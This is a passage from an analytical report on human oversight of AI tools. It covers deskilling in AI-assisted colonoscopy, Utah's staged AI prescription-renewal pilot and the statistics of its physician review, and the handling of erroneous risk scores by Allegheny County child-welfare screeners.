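Even if the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues propose that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while the AI was on, and a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

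Attention can change faster than skill. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The AI's advantage disappeared within a shift, perhaps because endoscopists tired of its alerts.

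The distinction matters because a reminder might reverse a lapse of attention, while a lost skill needs retraining. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose another reading, skill reallocation, in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. An endoscopist who trusts the AI to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the endoscopists had improved at anything else.

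In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that endoscopists wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching systematically. They also worry about serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer but were not counted in the Polish detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and say that better trials must determine whether the effect is real. Omer Ahmad is less cautious. In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, he calls the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

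### Studies that found no decline

The largest test since then, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres 28.3% of the time before the AI was introduced and 27.2% of the time after it was removed (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This result makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but not a smaller one.

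The seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After its removal their rate was 36.3%, but those with low rates had done few of the later examinations. After adjustment for who performed each examination, there was no clear change from the start (odds ratio 1.03). They also gained experience during the average of 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling.

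Pedersen and colleagues, who include the senior author of the Polish study, suggest that both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall in Poland, so another possible explanation is that endoscopists there missed mainly small growths, which the Norwegian measure ignores.

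A Japanese study counts against the idea that the effect appears only while endoscopists are using AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half the examination rooms at one centre and analysed 4,712 matched patients over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among endoscopists whose detection rates were already high at the start. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the AI were on the study team. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were highly experienced.

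In the Japanese data, endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Henry and East (2026) point out this gap in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, and suggest that the AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* attributes the gap to small numbers and unmeasured differences between the patients. That explanation is likelier, since the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and would be hard to overlook. But if the matching left unmeasured differences between the groups, changes in the patients over three years could also have hidden a decline in skill.

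For doctors still in training, AI might even build skill. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each performed after training. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI-trained endoscopists learned to look more thoroughly by checking the AI's frequent alerts, including false ones. But with only three people in each group, the difference could reflect the individuals or their teachers. The paper cites detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees elsewhere.

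The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. On present evidence, experienced endoscopists seem unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill, though a small or temporary one remains possible.

### Why unaided skill matters while the AI is on

A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill if the AI more than made up for it. The loss would still matter if the AI became unavailable, for example after a cyberattack, as the computer scientist Catherine Menon warns in the Science Media Centre's collection. Oversight also depends on unaided skill when the AI is working, because the endoscopist has to find the growths it fails to mark.

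Suppose 100 adenomas appear on the screen, and the endoscopist accepts every correct box the AI draws and spots a fixed share of the adenomas it leaves unboxed. The table compares an endoscopist who spots 80% of those unboxed adenomas with one whose share has fallen to 60%.

| State of the AI | Found by endoscopist at 80% | Found by endoscopist at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Marks 90 adenomas | 98 | 96 |
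| Marks 50 adenomas after a fault | 90 | 80 |
| Switched off | 80 | 60 |

If the endoscopist loses a quarter of their skill while the AI works well, the two together miss only two more adenomas in 100, which a hospital would be unlikely to notice. The loss becomes obvious only when the AI fails. The example is optimistic, because adenomas that the AI misses are probably harder than average for the endoscopist to find too.

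Deskilling would also distort the evidence for trusting the AI. Hospitals often judge an AI against what experts achieve without it, so if the experts get worse, the AI will look better without having improved.

### Practising without the AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov, and Siddique all recommend similar sessions with the AI switched off. None of them reports testing whether such sessions preserve skill.

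The Polish study gives this remedy little support. After the AI was introduced, endoscopists still performed 47% of the examinations in the study without it, which is probably more unaided practice than any hospital would schedule. If the AI did weaken their skills, that much practice did not prevent it. Ordinary unaided work may be poor practice, however, because an endoscopist who misses an adenoma rarely finds out. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Colonoscopy videos with known adenomas could provide the feedback without putting patients at risk, much as images of weapons inserted into baggage X-rays do for airport security officers.

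If AI helps as much as it did in the 44 trials, a hospital that switched it off for one examination in ten would find adenomas in about 0.8 fewer patients per 100 overall. Budzyń and colleagues note in their reply that many observational studies found no benefit from AI, so the reduction may be smaller in practice.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. The Norwegian and Japanese studies show that this is feasible, and it would reveal a loss of unaided skill that does not show in combined figures. Separate tracking works much better for a whole department than for one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations before and 800 after. The Polish endoscopists each averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A test on recorded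 videos could assess an individual much sooner, because every video could contain a known adenoma.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends that trainees gain basic competence in standard endoscopy before they adopt AI, with continuous monitoring afterwards (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*). Learning the skill first is a sensible precaution, but the small Polish comparison of trainees is some evidence against it, and neither the study nor the guideline establishes which order produces better endoscopists.

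Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which endoscopists would work periods with and without AI in random order. Such a trial could also assign some of them to regular practice with feedback, to test whether it counters the loss of unaided skill.

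## Prescription renewals in Utah and the staged removal of physician review

In the clinics and hospitals described so far, a doctor or clinical officer made the final decision, with or without AI. Utah is testing an arrangement that would remove that step for some prescription renewals. The company Doctronic runs an AI that renews prescriptions for long-term medicines. Under its agreement with the state, physicians check every renewal at first and only a sample later.

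Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms for Doctronic. The agreement runs for 12 months and covers 192 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners. Doctronic's service opened to patients around the start of 2026.

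### How a request is handled

A patient who has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list, can ask the AI to renew her prescription. She confirms that she is in Utah, enters the drug, chooses a pharmacy, uploads her ID and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks that the name matches her ID. It also searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a physician.

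Next, the AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working and what else she takes. It also asks about side effects, allergies and new illnesses, and whether she has had the appropriate laboratory tests. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If renewal seems appropriate, it recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. If her case is complex or raises a safety concern, it refers her to a physician, and she can ask for one at any point. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

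The AI therefore relies mostly on what the patient reports and what pharmacies have dispensed. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record could add, including test results, blood pressure readings, hospital discharge notes and diagnoses the patient may not mention. For example, a specialist might have stopped the woman's lisinopril last month because of a kidney problem, while the dispensing record still shows the prescription as active. A physician who reviews only the AI's file would not know this either.

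### The three phases

The signed agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has made it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of referred cases and an annual review |

In phase 1, a physician can stop a bad renewal, but in phase 2, the patient may have taken the pills before a physician reads the case. Review in phase 2 therefore mainly helps later patients by revealing faults in the system.

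A physician's name appears on the prescription in every phase, but in phase 3 at least nine in ten renewals will be issued without that physician having looked at the case, so the oversight is nominal. The state's licensing division also agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorised, if they had no direct contact with the patient. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that agreement.

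Early press reports, including MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, said phase 1 would last for 250 prescriptions per class of drug, but the signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Office, each group of drugs now advances separately after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, and each move to phase 2 still needs the Office's approval.

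Accounts of phase 2 conflict too. In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10% of cases in that phase. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in that phase, and the Office does not list a reduction in review among the changes. The 10% figure probably comes from phase 3. If the AI made ten serious errors in phase 2, a full review would cover all ten, while a 10% sample would include one on average.

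### The first five months

In May 2026, while the pilot was still in phase 1, the state released results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

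Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so readers cannot tell how precise the percentages are. If there were 250 cases, the AI would have recommended renewal in 180, and the 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. If there were 50, the interval would be about 78% to 97%.

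The table converts the percentages into outcomes per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Refer | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Refer | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 65 renewals that the first physician questioned matter most to the decision to reduce review. In phase 2, the AI would already have sent all 65 to the pharmacy. Most of them may be harmless. After about three months, the Office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at worst, and that it knew of no serious safety incidents.

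The 87 overly cautious referrals delay treatment but are otherwise fairly safe. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Unless tuning also makes the AI better at telling safe renewals from unsafe ones, the AI will approve more of both. Tuning would also make the earlier results less relevant, because they came from a more cautious system. The Office welcomes overcaution at this stage and says it is not rushing to reduce it.

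### How much the agreement rate proves

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the company needs good results to reach phase 2. There is no evidence that the company's interest influenced them, and they questioned one in eleven recommended renewals. But a regulator would normally want reviewers whose employer had no stake in the results.

A more serious problem is that the reviewers may have known the AI's answer before forming their own. The agreement has them review the AI's decision but does not require them to make their own first. Doctors in the heart-sound experiment sometimes abandoned a correct answer after seeing that an AI disagreed. If Doctronic's physicians would have questioned 18% of the renewals on their own, but dropped half of those doubts because the AI had approved the renewals, they would have reported 91% agreement.

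The 97% figure is weaker evidence than the 91% figure. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A second physician who approved half of those cases at random would have raised the rate from 91% to 95.5%. A fairer procedure would also send the second physician a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

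The results allow a rough estimate of how often both physicians would have approved a renewal. For about 6% of recommended renewals, the first physician raised questions but the second approved. If the two were interchangeable, the second would also have questioned about 6% that the first approved, and both would have approved only 85%. The same judgments could therefore give an approval rate of 97% if either physician's approval is enough, 91% if only the first physician's counts, or 85% if both must approve.

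The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible standard because physicians often differ about borderline cases, so no AI could agree with all of them. The estimate above is consistent with the slides' claim, since two interchangeable physicians would agree on 88% of the renewals, both approving 85% and both questioning 3%.

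But reviewers often agree by chance when most cases have the same answer. Two physicians who each approved 91% of renewals at random would agree 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two reviewers achieve, with 0 for none and 1 for all of it. Here it would be about 0.27, which is low. If physicians agree this little about which renewals are doubtful, an AI can match their level of agreement without being good at spotting them.

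Finally, the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the AI and both physicians can agree and all be wrong. MASAI avoided this problem by following women until missed cancers appeared. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but the agreement does not require it to contact patients to find out whether a renewal harmed them.

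### What 250 cases can rule out

Suppose physicians check 250 independent cases and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls below 5% when p is above about 1.2%. The result therefore rules out rates above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases (3/250 = 1.2%). At that rate, a service would make about 1,200 serious errors in every 100,000 renewals.

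| Cases checked without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The limits in the table assume that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, the upper limit after 250 apparently clean cases is 2.4%. The limits also assume that the cases are independent and resemble later ones. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients immediately return to renew a second or third drug. Three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than renewals for three patients, because one missing diagnosis could affect all three of that patient's renewals. This is a bigger problem under the current rule, which counts prescriptions, than under the original rule, which counted patients.

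The 250 patients in phase 1 average about 1.3 per drug across the 192 drugs. Common drugs probably account for most requests, so physicians could finish the phase without seeing a renewal for some of the others. Some evidence carries over between drugs, since every request goes through the same identity check and similar questions. But the AI could handle antihistamines perfectly and still fail to ask the right question about a blood thinner.

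The change to 250 prescriptions per group is therefore an improvement. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, phase 1 would require 2,250 prescriptions, including 250 for the five blood thinners. That would still average only 50 per drug, but the AI could no longer gain independence with blood thinners based on its record with vitamins.

Phase 3 has a similar statistical weakness. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in 1 of every 500. It would make two such errors a month, and a 10% random sample would include one every five months on average, while a 5% sample would include one every ten months. Sampling more heavily from the riskier drugs would find the most dangerous errors sooner without taking more of physicians' time.

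### Tests that would provide better evidence

Blinded review would require only a small change to phase 1. Physicians would record their decision before seeing the AI's, so they could no longer agree out of deference. The company could also mix in cases the AI had referred, so physicians could not assume the AI had approved every file they saw. Blinded physicians would still lack the facts missing from the file, but giving some reviewers the full health record would show how often those facts change the decision.

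A silent trial could provide far more cases without risk to patients. Utah clinics already handle thousands of renewal requests. Doctronic's AI could process the same requests in the background while each patient's usual clinic made the actual decision using its own records. Independent physicians could then review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. In Phase 1, the AI also cannot issue a renewal on its own, but there is no independent decision to compare with the AI's.

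Seeded errors would test whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. For example, a fictional file could show the AI recommending a renewal despite a new pregnancy or a dangerous drug combination. Testers posing as patients could test the AI itself. An outside team has already attacked the system and, the Office reports, found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but testing for misuse is different from testing whether the AI notices a contraindication in an honest patient's answers.

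The state should also set the criteria for advancing before it sees the results. The agreement lists measures for phase 1, such as the AI's approval rate and its agreement with physicians, but sets no pass marks. Without them, officials could see an agreement rate of 91% and only then decide that it is good enough. Useful criteria would include the minimum number of cases for each group of drugs, the highest acceptable rate of serious errors, how reviewers define an error, and what would send the AI back to full review.

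Human doctors also gain independence in stages, after examinations and years of supervised work. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a comparable licensing system for AI with common standards, according to TechTarget. In her commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that a company could make significant changes to an approved system without the same scrutiny. A criterion for advancing should therefore apply to a particular version of the system, with new tests after any major update.

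### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

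The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every refill, so the pilot was already operating "safely at the standard of care". It also said that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory, and it invited the board to look at the agreement rates as they came in.

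The reply is a reasonable defence of phase 1, provided the physicians' review is meaningful. It does not answer the objection to the later phases, because it relies on physician review, the safeguard that the pilot is designed to remove. In a letter to the board, the American College of Physicians opposed autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective.

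The state's better argument is that clinicians often don't reassess patients carefully at ordinary renewals either. In its memorandum, the Office notes that clinicians in busy practices approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. It also cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Some of them may go without the drug if an AI can't renew it, in which case requiring a perfect AI could do more harm than accepting one that makes occasional mistakes.

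The pilot has not yet produced the evidence this argument needs. The Office acknowledged after three months that it had no robust evidence of benefits, and the agreement includes no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way. The memorandum also concedes that emergency doctors can examine patients and that pharmacists may know theirs, while a full record matters most in managing chronic disease. It argues that the drug list already leaves out the medicines most sensitive to changes in test results. Yet it names metformin and statins, which are both on the list, as drugs for which test results are relevant.

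The criticism led to changes. The Office removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a headache medicine. In the memorandum, it also proposed that Doctronic ask patients on certain blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each refill and refer anyone who reports any to a physician. These patients would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about 90 days. The Office also wanted the company to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice. Officials and the medical board have since formed a joint working group.

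### The October 2026 expansion

In October 2026, Utah added three pilots, for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI diagnoses the condition and chooses a first treatment. To limit the risk, the state allows it to prescribe only drugs applied to the skin, and only for adults with milder acne. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

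The rules for the acne and therapy pilots are stricter than those Doctronic agreed to. As the Office describes them, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, a company must show at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI over hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops" (conditions such as pregnancy that must block treatment). Physicians then review the AI's decisions weekly, after it has made them, and later audit at least 10% each month. A severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

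Numerical criteria are a clear advance, but whether Doctronic's AI meets the 95% threshold depends on how the state counts agreement. On the same cases, it would fail at 91% under one method of counting and pass at 97% under another. The criterion also works properly only if physicians decide before seeing the AI's answer.

The hard-stop criterion needs enough difficult cases as well as enough cases overall. If only 30 of 300 patients have a condition that should block treatment, a perfect record on those 30 is still consistent with a miss rate of almost 10%. Testers posing as patients with such conditions could provide more cases.

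Utah is also bringing in outside evaluators. Auditing firms and academic health organisations will review decision logs with patients' identities removed and test the systems' safeguards, and approved evaluators will vet new proposals before they start. This addresses the conflict of interest in relying on a company's own physicians. The evaluators will learn more about the AI's mistakes if they can also obtain patients' health records and contact patients, because a decision log contains only the information the AI had.

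Doctronic's pilot was still in phase 1 in August 2026, and by then the state had started an independent review of its results. The original 12-month term ended in October. In its published answers as of late October, the Office said that it would have to decide on any continuation. It did not say there whether it had extended the agreement or allowed any group of drugs to enter phase 2.

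## Child-abuse hotline workers and judges who use risk scores

Staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, speak to the caller and can search the family's records themselves, whereas the physicians who check AI prescription renewals in Utah see little beyond the information the AI has gathered. Since 2016 the hotline staff have also had a computer-generated risk score, and for more than a year a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The fault let researchers study how experts respond to an algorithm's errors in real cases as well as in laboratory experiments, where doctors and teachers often leave such errors uncorrected.

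The tool is a statistical model that converts records into a number without an explanation. Findings about it may not apply to newer systems that generate fluent written arguments for their answers.

### What the score predicts and who can depart from it

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate reports of abuse. For other reports, such as neglect or a parent's drug use, staff decide whether to investigate ("screen in"). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps with these decisions.

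*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the tool, which the county used until late 2018. One model estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Both drew on county records of earlier child-welfare cases, crime, public benefits and behavioural health. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score for any child in the report.

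The call screener runs the tool after talking to the caller and entering the details. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the call and the report together take 25 to 35 minutes. Accounts differ on whether the screener makes a recommendation before or after seeing the score, so it is unclear whether the procedure amounts to cognitive forcing. A supervisor then reads the report, the recommendation and the score, and makes the decision.

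A foster-care score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor can decline to investigate if they document their reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors declined for 21% of children with such scores.

### Decisions when the displayed score was wrong

When the tool looked up a family's history, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could treat a parent with a criminal record as having none. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct entries in the county's databases.

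*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 that staff could choose whether to investigate. It compares the score staff saw with the one the model produced from corrected data. If staff had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated the same share of cases at any given displayed score, whether or not that score was right. The table shows what they did when the displayed score was from 11 to 15.

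| Cases with a displayed score of 11–15 | Investigated | Received services, of those investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All other cases | About 30% | 15% |

Staff investigated the under-scored families about twice as often, and the investigations more often led the county to offer services. After the tool was introduced, the share of all cases that staff investigated stayed at about 45%, but the share investigated among cases the corrected model rated as highest risk rose from 58% to 71%, so staff were not simply ignoring the tool.

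Staff did not fully correct for the low scores. They left about 40% of the under-scored families in the table uninvestigated, although more than half of those they did investigate went on to receive services. The uninvestigated families were probably at lower risk on average, but some may have needed help.

Staff were also much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova compared cases with the same displayed score and similar characteristics. Staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely when it was too high. They may have preferred to err on the side of investigating.

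The evidence is weakest for wrongly displayed "mandatory" flags. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those that should not have had a flag, which De-Arteaga and colleagues present as successful overriding. But in a 2022 follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. They also made a more useful comparison with similar cases that had no flag. The odds of investigation were about 2.4 times as high with a wrong flag (p = 0.02), and these investigations were less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues required p below 0.01, so they treat this only as a hint of automation bias. If the effect is real, requiring a supervisor to justify departures from the score may have discouraged some correct departures.

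The fault could only affect families that had a history to erase, so under-scored families were often riskier than their scores indicated. Anyone who used other information would have investigated more of them, so staff could correct for a wrong score without realising it was wrong.

Staff reduced the harm from individual errors but did not recognise that the system was malfunctioning, so their success is only limited evidence of effective oversight. The wrong scores continued for about a year and a half according to Cheng and colleagues, and until February 2019 according to Cheng and Chouldechova. An organisation that relies on staff to override bad outputs still needs someone to check that the tool is receiving the right data.

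### How workers reason about the score

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. In one case, the score seemed high because the tool had counted the risk from a child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the tool had not counted.

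Screeners also considered why someone was calling. Repeated reports can raise a family's score, but they may come from separated parents who keep reporting each other. Some staff gave old records little weight. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post by one of the researchers, quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

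In the case of the jailed father, the worker clearly had information the tool lacked. The old prison term is a more doubtful example, because the tool had that information too and the worker only disagreed about its importance. Workers can also use missing context as an excuse for keeping their first opinion. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and explained away disagreements with the score by saying that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. They rarely changed their decisions to match the score.

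Most of the Allegheny staff knew little about how their tool worked. The county deliberately withheld details because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff held guessing games about the scores and sometimes reran the tool without one family member to see what changed. Knowing the family seems to have mattered more than understanding the model for catching errors.

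Kawakami and colleagues also report that organisational pressures and incentives influenced how much workers relied on the score, whether or not they trusted it. A worker may therefore follow a score they privately disagree with.

### What helped the screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the successful overrides, but their study could not test them. Later research has tested one directly and provided some evidence for another.

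The best-supported explanation is that staff had information independent of the score. They treated cases with the same displayed score differently, in line with risks the score had missed, so they must have been using something else. The interviews and observations show that this included the records and the call. But no study has compared staff who could search the records with staff who could not, so the relative importance of the two sources is unknown.

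The fault was also unusually easy to compensate for, because the databases still held the history that the tool had lost, and a worker who looked up the family could see it. If the databases had been wrong, they would have misled both the worker and the tool. A reviewer needs a source of information that doesn't fail along with the AI, and for some errors that source could only have been the caller.

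Cheng and Chouldechova also tested another plausible explanation, that screeners could compensate for wrong scores because many had learned the job before the tool arrived in 2016. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked both before and after its arrival, with 16 juniors, who had started later. The two groups compensated equally well for scores that were too low. Excluding "mandatory" cases, such errors were associated with an investigation rate about 15 percentage points higher among juniors and 14 higher among seniors, which was not a significant difference. Juniors followed the score slightly more closely, with each extra point associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in their investigation rate, compared with 0.8 for seniors.

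This is good evidence that individual screeners did not need earlier experience to compensate for the fault, but the office may still have needed experienced people. Supervisors made the final decisions, and three of the four supervisors Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had done their job without the tool. Staff also sat close together and discussed puzzling scores, so junior staff could learn from senior staff. If deskilling occurs, it may become visible only after all the experienced staff have left.

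The score was added to the phone call instead of replacing it, so screeners still had to listen to the allegation and write a report. This may have helped, as may the time they had to look into a case, but neither effect is proven because both conditions applied to every screener, leaving no group for comparison. De-Arteaga and colleagues also wonder about the lack of explanations. If the tool had displayed the false zeros, staff might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the databases.

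### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had relied on the score alone, investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They first reported that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under the workers' decisions. The county then supplied corrected data. The figures below come from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which uses the corrected data.

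| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the score | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The disparity in the workers' decisions hardly changed when they began using the tool. They reduced it only relative to the larger disparity that the score alone would have produced.

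The comparison is also slightly uneven because the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the workers with a policy based on the score that investigated the same number of cases. That policy would have investigated 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases. The workers investigated 62% and 53%, so their gap was still smaller, at 9 percentage points instead of 15.

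A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better. In the original analysis, the score alone was right more often than the workers (51.0% versus 46.5%), but in the corrected data the workers were right more often (50.4% versus 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues conclude that neither can be called more accurate. An investigation can lead to foster care, so the decision affects the outcome researchers use to judge it. Workers also care about immediate safety, which the score does not predict.

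Human discretion does not always narrow racial gaps. Cheng and Chouldechova describe research from Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without cash bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

### The county's tool today

Allegheny County still uses the tool and presents it as support for staff, who combine the score with their own expertise. In late 2018, the county introduced a second version, which dropped public-benefits data and added birth records and broad categories of allegation. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the score estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years.

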